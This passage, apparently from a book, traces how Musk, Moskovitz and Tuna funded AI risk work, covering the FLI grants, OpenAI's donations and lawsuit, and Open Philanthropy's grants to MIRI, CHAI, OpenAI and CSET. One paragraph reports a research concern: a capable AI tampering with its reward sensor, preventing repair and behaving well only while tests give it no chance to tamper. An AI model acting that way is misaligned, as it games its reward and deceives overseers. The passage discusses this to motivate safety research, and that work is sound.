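Musk's money also reached MIRI, the small independent institute that Thiel and Tallinn had supported directly. Benja Fallenstein won $250,000 there for the project described in the Future of Life Institute's *Aligning Superintelligence With Human Interests*. The plan was to build simplified mathematical models of very capable AI, much as the Russian engineer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out the equations of rocket flight decades before anyone reached space. One aim was a better model of a "corrigible" agent, one that does not resist when its programmers try to fix mistakes in its goals. The programme also paid Russell, a Berkeley professor, to approach a closely related problem from a different direction.

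According to the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control*, Heather Roff, then a researcher at the University of Denver, won a grant of $136,918 to work out what human control over weapons should mean. The project had little to do with superintelligence. Within a year she had co-written a briefing for diplomats at a United Nations meeting in Geneva. The briefing, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), starts from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force with no human control, and that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a screen lights up, without understanding the situation, does not really have control either.

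A few smaller grants went to the rationalist community around San Francisco. The Center for Applied Rationality got $111,757 to teach reasoning skills to promising AI students, and a related summer programme for mathematically gifted teenagers got $88,050. Musk's money also funded many projects unrelated to superintelligence, including studies of unemployment, financial trading robots and legal liability.

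### What the programme did for the field

Before 2015 most of the people working on AI risk worked at small institutes such as MIRI and Bostrom's, and many computer scientists thought the subject eccentric. The grants gave university researchers a respectable reason to take it up and made it easier for their doctoral students to justify a thesis on it. The winners included Thomas Dietterich, president of the main professional association for AI researchers, and Francesca Rossi, president of a major international AI conference.

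Open Philanthropy reviewed the programme after a year and a half. FLI had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers, and grantees had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. The reviewers thought the programme had made AI safety look more legitimate and had led researchers in related areas to consider working on it. They also noticed more sympathetic press coverage, but could not say how much of it the grants had caused.

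A more concrete example of influence is that Russell persuaded the US National Science Foundation to include some language like FLI's in one of its calls for proposals. An official had contacted him partly because of the open letter, so the signatures may have mattered more here than Musk's money.

The reviewers were less happy with some of the research. They had become more worried that academics would relabel work they already planned to do as safety research, a common response to new funding. Many of the three-year projects received only about $60,000 a year, less than the reviewers would have expected one graduate student to cost. Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI run the programme before joining Open Philanthropy, listed four projects as especially good for the growth of the field and nine more that Open Philanthropy might have funded itself. Together these made up about a third of the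 37 projects, though Dewey had little confidence in the list.

Deep learning, the technique behind nearly all of today's leading AI systems, was also under-represented among the winners. Some strong applicants from leading institutions had dropped out between the two stages, possibly because FLI had told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. The programme probably did more to make the subject respectable than to solve its technical problems, but that still seems a good return for $7 million spread over 37 teams. However, these judgements come from a funder that had put its own money into the round, and FLI staff read the review before publication.

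### Who promised OpenAI $1 billion

Five months after the awards, Musk helped to launch OpenAI, most of whose work would not have been eligible for FLI's grants. It set out to build more capable AI and to make sure that the benefits reached everyone. OpenAI (2015) introduced itself on 11 December as a nonprofit co-chaired by Musk and the investor Sam Altman, and it was betting heavily on deep learning.

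The launch announcement named nine funders, including Musk, Altman, LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel, Amazon's cloud computing business and Greg Brockman, who became OpenAI's chief technology officer. "In total, these funders have committed $1 billion," OpenAI wrote, adding that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years. The pledge was joint, but some later reports, including Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026), have credited it to Musk alone.

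The confusion can be traced to an email Musk sent in November 2015. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them this would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He proposed announcing $1 billion and privately offered to make up any shortfall: "This is real. I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide" (Fortune, 2024).

OpenAI (2024) said that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, or roughly $135 million in total. That was less than a seventh of the $1 billion in commitments it had announced. Taken literally, Musk's email would have obliged him to give about $900 million, but it set no deadline, and OpenAI had said that it did not need the money soon.

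### How much Musk gave

The most reliable figure for Musk's gifts to OpenAI comes from his testimony in the lawsuit he brought against it in 2024, which went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million," he said. *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026) dates the payments from December 2015 to May 2017. Musk had posted in 2023 that he had donated $100 million. When OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told him in court that this was untrue, Musk replied, "I was mistaken," according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

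| Figure | Who gave it | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | OpenAI, in 2015 | The joint commitment of all nine funders |
| $100 million | Musk, in 2023 | His own donations, a figure he later withdrew |
| Less than $45 million | OpenAI, in 2024 | What the nonprofit raised from Musk |
| $38 million | Musk, in court in 2026 | His donations in money |

A figure of about $44 million also circulates and is compatible with the two lower figures. Musk stopped his quarterly $5 million gifts in May 2017, but his lawyers said he kept contributing until 2020, as Entrepreneur reported. In court, OpenAI's side listed rent for its San Francisco offices separately from the $38 million. The rent probably explains most of the difference. Musk also gave Teslas to several of OpenAI's leaders and told the jury he had paid full price for them.

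Musk argued that the dollar total left out most of his contribution. He said he had also given OpenAI his name and ideas, and that "without me, it would not exist". The claim has some merit. Brockman acknowledged that Musk could call Microsoft's chief executive about computing power, which Brockman could not have done himself. He also testified that Musk was "very polarizing", attracting some recruits and putting off others.

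### What the gifts were for

Musk told the court that he had given to a charity and that OpenAI's leaders had then "looted" it. He meant that most of the nonprofit's value had moved into a for-profit company in which Brockman, for one, held a stake worth about $30 billion. Musk had no contract governing his donations and had relied on OpenAI's stated mission and corporate charter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026). "If you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit," he said. "What more do you need to know?" His lawyers also produced a September 2017 email in which Altman told Musk that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

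OpenAI replied that nobody had promised it would remain a nonprofit forever and that the gifts came without conditions. Brockman and Sam Teller, Musk's former chief of staff, both testified that they had never heard Musk attach any. OpenAI's lawyers added that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company in 2017, provided he ran it. According to OpenAI's timeline of the dispute, he demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the post of chief executive, and in September 2017 he set up a company for the purpose. Musk answered that he expected his majority to shrink quickly as new investors came in. The other founders refused his demands. He then proposed that OpenAI join Tesla, and he left in February 2018.

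Musk and OpenAI were closer on principle than their language suggests. Musk said he could accept a for-profit arm "in service to" the nonprofit, and OpenAI maintains that its nonprofit still controls the company. They disagree about how large the commercial side could grow before the charity became an afterthought. Musk put no limit in writing when he donated, which left the question for others to decide. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims without deciding whose account of the gifts was right. Musk said he would appeal.

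Musk was much stricter with FLI than with OpenAI. He specified the subject of the $6 million and how much of it FLI could spend each year, while the $38 million for OpenAI had no written terms. But he had a leadership role at OpenAI and could stop paying. Ilya Sutskever, who became its research director, had worried in a text message of November 2015 that the work would become stressful and that, with Musk bankrolling it, it would be hard to stop. During the argument over control in 2017, Musk withheld his money, and Hoffman covered salaries in the meantime.

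Whether the gifts count as support for AI risk research depends on what one thinks of OpenAI's plan. Musk testified that he wanted a nonprofit because he worried about safety and did not want companies like Google to control the technology. On this view, building advanced AI first is a way to make it safe. Many people who worry about AI, including some who worked at OpenAI, think that racing to build it increases the danger.

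Josh Achiam, now OpenAI's chief futurist, testified that at Musk's farewell meeting in February 2018 Musk seemed to want to race towards human-level AI, because someone else might do the wrong thing with it. Achiam told him that this was unsafe, and Musk called him a jackass. Dario Amodei, then a colleague and now the head of Anthropic, later gave Achiam a golden trophy shaped like a jackass. Brockman recalled Musk saying at the time that he would not work on safety, because catching up with Google mattered more. Both witnesses hold valuable stakes in OpenAI, Achiam's worth over $50 million, and had a strong motive to make Musk look reckless. But in emails shown in court, Musk also urged a merger with Tesla as the only way to compete with Google, which fits their account.

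### Praise for Bostrom and MacAskill

In August 2014 Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter as "worth reading" and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Five months later he promised FLI the $10 million, and the largest grant from that money went to Bostrom.

On 2 August 2022 Musk called William MacAskill's forthcoming book *What We Owe the Future* "worth reading" and added, "This is a close match for my philosophy." Benzinga reported the post the same day in *Elon Musk Says This Upcoming Book Is 'Close Match' For His Philosophy*. The post gave the book free publicity, and it became a bestseller, but MacAskill was also giving many interviews at the time, and it is not known how many sales came from the post.

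According to The New York Times' *How a Scottish Moral Philosopher Got Elon Musk's Number*, MacAskill replied to Musk with a long thread setting out where they agreed and the many places where they did not. One disagreement was over settling space in the near future, which is the purpose of Musk's rocket company SpaceX.

### The texts about Twitter

MacAskill and Musk met at the 2015 conference at Google, where Musk spoke on a panel about AI. They got to know each other better through Igor Kurganov, a professional poker player and effective altruist who briefly advised Musk on philanthropy.

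In March 2022, when Musk was considering buying Twitter, MacAskill texted him on behalf of Sam Bankman-Fried. In a message quoted by The New York Times, MacAskill wrote that Bankman-Fried had for some time been thinking about buying Twitter and "making it better for the world", and he offered to put the two men in touch. When Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill answered, "Very much so!" The messages became public later that year, when a court released Musk's texts in the litigation over the purchase.

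Bankman-Fried did not join the bid, and told The New York Times that he was unsure what Musk's goals for Twitter would be. No money moved, so the only patronage was an introduction between two billionaires, made by MacAskill, a philosopher. MacAskill had known Bankman-Fried for ten years and had encouraged him to earn money in order to give it away. People took MacAskill's word seriously because they thought he had no interest in the money, and he was using that trust to help with a corporate takeover worth tens of billions of dollars. It is not obvious that buying a social network would have passed the movement's own tests for a good use of charitable funds.

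### Did Musk's giving match the philosophy?

By MacAskill's definition, an effective altruist acts on the ideas as well as agreeing with them, so the relevant evidence is Musk's giving. The New York Times wrote that he "has not officially joined the movement", which seems right, although there is no official way to join.

The $10 million for FLI fits the movement's priorities very well, because it went to a problem that had little other funding, through a process that rewarded impact per dollar. Open Philanthropy counted eight grants from it to people or organisations within effective altruism. But Musk did not select those grants, and he said he made the gift because he was worried about AI, as he had been before he met MacAskill.

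His record on global poverty is much weaker. In 2021, according to The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, the head of the United Nations World Food Programme called on Musk and Jeff Bezos to give $6 billion. Musk said he would donate if the UN could prove that the money would end world hunger. The programme's head replied that it would not, but that it would save 42 million people from starvation, and supplied a plan. As far as the public record shows, Musk gave the programme nothing, and soon afterwards he put a similar amount into his own foundation.

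The programme's figures work out at about $143 a person, about one-fortieth of the $5,500 it takes to save a life with bednets. Effective altruists would rightly have doubted the comparison, because feeding a hungry person for a year does not always save a life. But they would have argued about the figure and looked for the best alternative, whereas Musk asked for proof that $6 billion would end world hunger. No charity could pass that test, including those that distribute bednets.

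Musk had committed the money he transferred to his foundation, but the foundation had not yet given it to charities. Critics called the transfer a tax dodge, which is less accurate because money in a foundation has to go to charity eventually. The Conversation overstates the movement's standards when it describes giving only to rigorously studied organisations as a core principle of effective altruism. Nobody had rigorously studied FLI in 2015, and the movement has never held AI research to that standard.

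Musk's FLI pledge and OpenAI donations together come to $48 million, or about 0.02 per cent of the $220 billion he was worth in the autumn of 2022. The percentage is only a rough indication of the scale of his giving, because his fortune was far smaller when he gave the money and he made other gifts. Still, many effective altruists on ordinary salaries had pledged 10 per cent of their income, and a tenth of Musk's fortune would have exceeded the whole of Moskovitz and Tuna's.

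### The charge that longtermism flatters the powerful

Some critics saw Musk's enthusiasm as a reason to distrust longtermism. If the distant future matters enormously, almost any grand project can look like a moral duty, and billionaires are the people most able to start one. Musk has presented SpaceX as insurance against human extinction and self-driving cars as a way to save lives. The Conversation points out that better public transport and road safety laws would also save lives, without enriching the owner of Tesla. A billionaire who believes his businesses are already saving humanity can conclude that longtermism requires nothing more of him, and he can hardly be proved wrong, since nobody alive will see how the far future turns out.

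MacAskill's reply was partly practical. He told The New York Times that it would be a really good thing to do if he could persuade very rich people to "not buy yachts" and to spend the money on pandemic preparedness, AI safety, bednets and animal welfare instead. Longtermists can also point out that their view, taken seriously, gives grounds for criticizing Musk. Some of them think a corporate race into space could end in conflict or tyranny. And if Musk were a longtermist who believed that AI was the biggest threat to humanity, he would have to explain why he spent about a thousand times as much on Twitter as on AI safety and OpenAI combined.

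That reply defends the theory well, since a view is no less true because a billionaire likes it, but it is less convincing as a defence of how the movement behaved. MacAskill was willing to disagree with Musk publicly, as he did in a thread in August 2022. But his texts from March of that year show him eager to help Musk and Bankman-Fried buy Twitter together, with little more to go on than Bankman-Fried's wish to make it "better for the world".

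## How Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's fortune became grants

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved much more slowly than Musk, who promised FLI his $10 million ten days after the Puerto Rico meeting ended. They pledged most of their fortune to charity in 2010 but made their first sizeable grant for AI risk research only in 2015. In the meantime they helped build an organisation to advise them. Its staff published their reasons for most of the large grants, including their doubts, so this money is far easier to follow than Musk's or Thiel's.

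### From Facebook shares to a foundation

Moskovitz left Facebook in 2008 and started Asana, a software company. In December 2010 he and Tuna, then a reporter at The Wall Street Journal, signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by billionaires to donate at least half of their wealth. They were the youngest couple to have signed. The pledge is not legally binding and sets no timetable.

The couple founded Good Ventures in 2011. Moskovitz kept running Asana, while Tuna left journalism to work full time on their giving. She interviewed hundreds of people, most of whom told her to follow her passions. Moskovitz and Tuna write in *Our Story* that this advice "didn't get us very far", because they cared most about having a large effect, whatever the cause.

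A conversation with Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell helped more. He told them that iodine deficiency is a leading cause of intellectual disability and that countries can easily prevent it by adding iodine to salt. The couple wondered how many other problems were like that. Tuna joined GiveWell's board in April 2011, and Good Ventures funded GiveWell's recommended charities that December. In June 2012 the two organisations said they would act as a single team.

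GiveWell recommended charities with strong evidence behind them. The couple also wanted to fund work such as scientific research or campaigns to change the law, which could not yet have such evidence. GiveWell explored this kind of giving through a side project, GiveWell Labs, which it renamed the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* listed a complete split from GiveWell as a goal, but the project became a separate organisation only in 2017.

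The operation was still small in December 2015, when The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Wringing the Most Good Out of a Facebook Fortune* reported ten full-time staff and 20 part-timers, most in their 20s and 30s. Good Ventures had made $77 million in grants by then. About a third was a single $25 million gift to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor households. The Open Philanthropy Project accounted for only $15.4 million in grants, though it expected to eventually grant hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

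Facebook shares become grant money when the couple transfer them to a foundation or a similar charitable fund. The fund can sell the shares almost free of the capital gains tax that the couple would have paid, so nearly the whole value is available for grants. Until the transfer, the couple own the shares, whose value rises and falls with the market. In a November 2022 post quoted in Sempere's *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding*, Moskovitz put the amount already in foundations at about $3 billion. The couple still owned the rest of what they meant to give.

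### Who decides on a grant

A staff member called an investigator first studies the applicant and writes up the case for funding. Senior leaders then discuss the write-up with the investigator and decide whether to give "conditional approval". According to Open Philanthropy, this usually takes a week or two. A grants team then collects details from the applicant and seeks formal approval.

Another organization then pays the grant. Open Philanthropy's *Governance* lists the Good Ventures Foundation among the most common payers, along with donor-advised funds and a "social welfare organization", a type of nonprofit that can lobby more freely than an ordinary charity.

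At first, getting a grant approved meant emailing Tuna. As the number of grants grew, she and Karnofsky could no longer study every one, so Open Philanthropy limited how much each programme officer, the person in charge of a cause, could spend without convincing them. The two had to agree with at least half of the officer's grantmaking, measured in dollars. Up to another 40 per cent could go to grants that they could imagine supporting if they knew more. The last 10 per cent was at the officer's discretion, with only basic checks, and could go to projects that Tuna and Karnofsky might well think were mistakes.

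The couple therefore chose their advisers and could refuse a grant, but the staff made most of the choices among grants. Karnofsky had a lot of influence over which causes to enter. He defended this in 2016, writing for Open Philanthropy that risky philanthropy depends on judgement and that the organisation had deliberately given individual leaders' views major weight. By then his views on AI had reversed, and the couple's giving changed accordingly.

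### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Open Philanthropy judged causes by three criteria. Importance is how many people a problem affects and how badly. Neglectedness is how little money and attention it gets from others. Tractability is how likely more work is to help.

If two problems are equally harmful and equally hard to solve, but one attracts $1 billion a year and the other $10 million, a $10 million grant adds 1 per cent to spending on the first and doubles spending on the second. Funders tend to pick the best projects first, so the second problem probably has better ones left to fund. But people may be ignoring a problem because nobody can do anything about it, so neglect alone is a poor guide.

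Karnofsky combined the criteria with what he called hits-based giving, which accepts many failures for the sake of a few very large successes. If nine grants of $1 million achieve nothing and a tenth does as much good as $50 million of ordinary giving, the ten together do five times as much good as $10 million given in the ordinary way. But a funder with nine failures and no hit yet looks the same as a funder with bad judgement, and for AI risk the wait for a hit could last decades.

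### How Karnofsky changed his mind about AI

Karnofsky first heard about AI risk in 2007 from people close to the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI. In his 2016 account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he recalls that the subject fascinated him, but he assumed that if experts ignored it, they had good reasons. He also thought the institute's people overestimated their abilities, because they seemed to think they might build human-level AI themselves, well ahead of everyone else.

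Karnofsky published a long critique of the institute in 2012. One of its main objections was that future AI might work as a tool rather than an agent. A tool works out an answer and shows it to someone, as a route planner does, while an agent acts on its own conclusions to reach a goal. If people could build very capable AI as a tool, they could inspect its plans before anything happened, which would remove much of the danger. Karnofsky suspected that computer scientists had a similar argument in mind but weren't bothering to make it.

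After Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI, he found that most of their colleagues had no argument for dismissing its risks. They were uninterested, or afraid of looking unserious. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule it, but Stuart Russell agreed with its central worry. The book's critics did not persuade Karnofsky, and none of them used his own argument that AI could be built as tools rather than agents. Progress in deep learning and in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results, also suggested that agents might be easier to build than tools and that people would struggle to see how either worked.

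He concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise, so the experts' silence had never been evidence that the risk was small. That seems right, but it only removes an argument against worrying about AI. He relied heavily on a small circle of advisers and effective altruists for the case for worrying, and he admitted that they might be an echo chamber.

The Puerto Rico conference settled his doubts about whether serious researchers would take the subject up. Even so, in March 2015 Open Philanthropy ranked AI below biosecurity, in a second group with geoengineering and geomagnetic storms. The staff already considered AI risk highly important but were unsure it was still neglected, because Musk had just promised $10 million. Their worry was reasonable. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the budgets of MIRI and Bostrom's Oxford institute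 at about $1 million a year each, so Musk's gift was about five times their combined annual budgets.

### The case for AI in 2016

A year later the doubt was gone. Musk was now focusing on OpenAI, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder of similar size. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he argued that AI risk was an outstanding opportunity for a donor in Open Philanthropy's position.

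Karnofsky's argument for the importance of AI risk depended on "transformative AI", which he defined in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at 10 per cent or more, though he was much surer that the chance was at least 1 per cent. At 10 per cent, the stakes would have to be more than ten times those of a problem that is certainly relevant for AI to be the more important problem. Karnofsky thought they were, because the technology might let a dictator or terrorist do nearly unlimited damage, or might cause a global catastrophe by accident. He did not think such accidents were likely overall if people took precautions.

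His biggest reservation had long been tractability, since the technology might be more than a century away and work done in 2016 could easily be useless by then. He changed his mind partly because he had found technical problems that people could already study. One concerns a system trained to earn as much reward as possible. A program that plays Atari games can earn reward only by scoring points, but a far more capable system with access to the outside world could tamper with the sensor that reports its reward and then prevent anyone from repairing it. It might behave perfectly in tests because it would not yet have the chance to tamper. Researchers could look for training methods without this flaw long before anyone built such a system.

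Karnofsky also argued that even if a particular line of research failed, the grants would have brought more capable people into the field. This makes the case for the grants stronger but also harder to refute, since almost any grant that pays researchers will add some to the field.

To test his views, he and his colleagues asked to talk to 35 AI researchers they had no strong ties to, and talked to 25. They met fewer sceptics than they had expected. Most of the researchers had not thought much about the risks but seemed broadly supportive. But a few prominent people who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk, so the sample probably overrepresented supportive researchers.

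Karnofsky worried about doing harm as well as wasting money. Publicity about AI risk could encourage alarmist reporting and lead governments to regulate too early, which might slow useful research or drive it abroad. For 2016 he mainly committed senior staff time, because few projects were ready to fund.

### The Future of Life Institute and Berkeley

Open Philanthropy had already made one grant by then, adding $1,186,000 to the programme that FLI was running with Musk's money in 2015. Staff read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, a paid technical adviser, and decided that $6 million would leave good proposals unfunded. They promised at least $1 million around May, attended the panel meeting in June, and then funded the proposals that the panel rated highly but could not afford.

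GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) gives two main reasons for the grant. The extra projects were worth funding, and the staff did not want to discourage good applicants to the first call for proposals aimed at bringing mainstream academics into AI safety. The staff also acknowledged that FLI was asking them for money while helping them judge the applications, and that its early estimate of how many were excellent turned out to be too optimistic.

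The first large grant for a new institution went to Russell, at the University of California, Berkeley. In August 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to start the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence. Russell did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new money. He had about $340,000 from FLI and some from other funders, but most of it was already committed.

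Open Philanthropy (2016) hoped that a centre at a leading university would make AI safety a normal part of computer science and easier for students to learn about. Its staff had been studying how earlier philanthropists built new academic fields, and had found that they very often funded new centres. They also thought no comparably senior academic cared as much as Russell about the risks that worried them. They gave only a 50 per cent chance that the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year within two years and have a reasonably good reputation. The grant was renewed in January 2021. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) lists the renewal as $11,955,246 over five years, after an adjustment in 2024.

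### MIRI: paying for research they doubted

MIRI was harder to judge because it worked largely outside universities, on mathematical questions that few people understood. Open Philanthropy asked it for five of its best recent results. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed the results, and Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research plan. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their assessments.

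The advisers were not impressed by the MIRI research they reviewed. In its summary, Open Philanthropy compared the work to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers also thought the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came within 20 years through deep learning. MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for.

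Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 anyway, after deciding against a larger grant of about $1.5 million a year for two years. Its staff were unsure of their own verdict, and they credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem in detail as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else did. Part of the money was meant to thank MIRI's staff for the time they had spent on the review. MIRI (2016) called it the largest grant in its history, a sign of how little money the field still had.

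About thirteen months later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years. The main reason, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017), was that one outstanding machine learning researcher had very positively reviewed a single result, logical induction, which is a method for giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. The staff were still sceptical of most of the advisers' arguments, but they now thought that MIRI had a real chance of producing something extremely valuable. They had also made more AI grants by then, so a large one to MIRI would look less like an endorsement of its approach over others.

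The next two grants, each over two years, were $2,652,500 in February 2019 and $7,703,750 in February 2020. A committee on support for effective altruism set both amounts by combining its members' judgements. Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, provided $1.46 million of the 2020 grant, and Open Philanthropy's main funders provided the rest. MIRI (2020) expected to receive $4.38 million a year from Open Philanthropy, roughly 60 per cent of its budget for 2020 and 2021. That was nearly three times the annual sum Open Philanthropy had refused in 2016. One strong review and a hits-based approach can explain some of the increase, but Open Philanthropy's published reasons became much less detailed as the grants grew.

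### OpenAI: $30 million and a board seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, paid at $10 million a year for three years. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for more alignment research and serious study of future policy problems.

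The grant was unrestricted, and most of OpenAI's work at the time was on making AI more capable. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that the case for the grant depended on the partnership rather than on what the money would buy. Its staff wanted to be close to any leading laboratory that was openly trying to build transformative AI, and they thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted that description best. Safety researchers would need such laboratories to do their work, and a laboratory that took the risks seriously could make safety research more respectable.

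The same reasoning explained the size of the grant. The staff expected that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would have far more influence than any group that worked only on reducing risk. They also found it hard to plan more than ten years ahead and thought a seat at OpenAI would help them respond to whatever happened. OpenAI would not depend on their funding because it had other large donors, while the small institutes they supported were more dependent on it.

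They had disagreed with OpenAI when it started, because it emphasised spreading AI widely and they thought some discoveries might need to stay secret to prevent misuse. By 2017 they no longer saw any clear disagreement, though they expected new ones to arise.

They turned out to be right about OpenAI's importance. It is much harder to tell whether having Karnofsky on the board made OpenAI safer, because boards do most of their work in private and nobody can know what would have happened with a different director.

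### The think tank at Georgetown

Open Philanthropy's largest AI grant gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank that would do policy research and advise the US government on AI and other new technologies. Open Philanthropy made the award in January 2019, and the university announced it on 28 February, according to *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (Muehlhauser 2019). Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the grant, had run MIRI.

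In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019), Open Philanthropy expected governments to act on AI more often as it improved. It thought American security officials seemed too focused on staying ahead of other countries. A country can have the best technology and still suffer an accident or enter an arms race that leaves everyone less safe. Good advisers might make officials more alert to both risks.

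Much of the case rested on CSET's director, Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence agencies' research organisation. He knew the officials CSET wanted to reach and shared Open Philanthropy's interest in cost-effective ways of doing good. Its staff wrote that they would have to reconsider their support if he left. They also repeated Karnofsky's fear of early regulation, which a Washington think tank could make more likely.

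Two further grants in 2021, of $8 million in January and $38.92 million in August, brought the total to almost $102 million.

### How much of the money went to AI

| Recipient | Grants before November 2022 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| CSET, Georgetown | $55m (2019), $8m and $38.92m (2021) | $101.9m |
| OpenAI | $30m (2017) | $30.0m |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5.56m (2016), $0.2m (2019), $11.96m (2021) | $17.7m |
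| MIRI, general support | $0.5m (2016), $3.75m (2017), $2.65m (2019), $7.7m (2020) | $14.6m |
| FLI's grant programme | $1.19m (2015) | $1.2m |

These grants, the couple's best known in AI, total about $165 million. More than 60 per cent of that went to policy analysts at CSET, though people often picture the couple's AI money going to mathematicians and computer scientists.

AI made up a much smaller share of the couple's total giving. The FLI grant was about 1.5 per cent of the $77 million that Good Ventures had given by December 2015. By August 2022 Good Ventures had given roughly $1.7 billion, and the grants in the table equal about a tenth of that. AI's true share was higher, because the table leaves out many smaller AI grants and the 2018 grant to Bostrom's institute.

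Global health received the most money from Open Philanthropy in most years, according to Sempere's November 2022 chart of its grants by cause. Global catastrophic risks usually came second from 2017 onwards. AI was the largest item in that category in most years, followed by biosecurity. Even in the year of the first CSET grant, Open Philanthropy expected to spend less on AI than on either global health or scientific research.

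Money for building the effective altruist movement is harder to separate out because Open Philanthropy now divides this work between two programmes, one for people working on catastrophic risks and one for effective giving and careers. Some grants also fit more than one category. MIRI did AI research, for example, but the committee that set its later grants was meant to support effective altruism.

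As of 2026, the couple have given away more than $5 billion through Good Ventures, according to Moskovitz and Tuna.

### Conflicts of interest and the cost of a board seat

When Open Philanthropy published its grant to OpenAI, it disclosed the ties between the two organizations. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Critics of the grant got much of their material from this disclosure.

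It also described how the grant came about. OpenAI first asked for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a broader partnership. Open Philanthropy's staff then visited OpenAI and consulted other laboratories, safety groups and their own technical advisers. But they had relied largely on those advisers' views in judging OpenAI to be one of the two best-placed organisations, and two of the advisers worked there. Open Philanthropy disclosed this conflict of interest but did not remove it. A review by people with no ties to OpenAI would have been more reassuring, although few qualified people were available in 2017.

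Ben Hoffman, who had been a research analyst at GiveWell in 2015, made a different complaint. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, it must be getting a respected safety funder's approval from the deal instead. He called this "mutual validation" and thought it made the other safety groups look less important.

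The money probably mattered more than Hoffman supposed. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was more than a fifth of the roughly $135 million that OpenAI's nonprofit raised in all. His point about approval was stronger. Open Philanthropy had said it hoped that working with a leading laboratory would lend legitimacy to AI safety, but the partnership could also lend legitimacy to OpenAI. A funder known for worrying about AI risk was now a partner of a company-like laboratory trying to build the technology, which made it easier for people who shared that worry to take jobs there.

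### One funder and a small field

Open Philanthropy's staff knew they could distort a field in which few others gave much. They said they often hesitated to provide too large a share of any organisation's funding. Yet from 2017 they aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget, and they paid to launch both the Berkeley centre and CSET. A researcher who disagreed with them had few other sources for a grant of that size.

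The same people were also involved in several of these grants. Amodei helped to assess the FLI applications in 2015, reviewed MIRI's papers in 2016, and was working at OpenAI when it received the $30 million. Helen Toner went from GiveWell and Open Philanthropy to CSET, where she was director of strategy. In 2015 she had shared a house with Hoffman and Nate Soares, the head of MIRI. GiveWell listed that household in its disclosures for the FLI grant, along with many other friendships and former jobs.

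Some of this was unavoidable when so few people worked on AI risk, and the staff tried to counter it. They paid outside academics to review MIRI, sought out sceptics and gave MIRI money partly because it disagreed with most of their advisers. The MIRI grants suggest that they could support an approach they doubted. But they had long known MIRI, which belonged to the same movement, and an outsider with equally unusual ideas might not have got a 100-hour hearing.

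Other critics doubted that anyone could choose among causes in this way. William Schambra of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that calculating the future lives saved by preventing catastrophes was "a total crock". The Berkeley economist Ted Miguel was friendlier, but doubted that a single organisation could become expert in everything from asteroids to criminal justice. Tuna did not reply directly to either man, but said in the same article that she did not believe in an objectively best cause and that her staff were "trying to make the best bets that we can make".

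## Sam Bankman-Fried and earning to give

Sam Bankman-Fried, unlike Moskovitz and Tuna, set out to get rich in order to give. Effective altruists persuaded him that he could do the most good this way, and others in the movement then supplied his trading firm's first staff and most of its early capital. He explained his theory of how much risk a donor should take in several interviews in 2022, months before FTX failed.

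### Lunch with MacAskill

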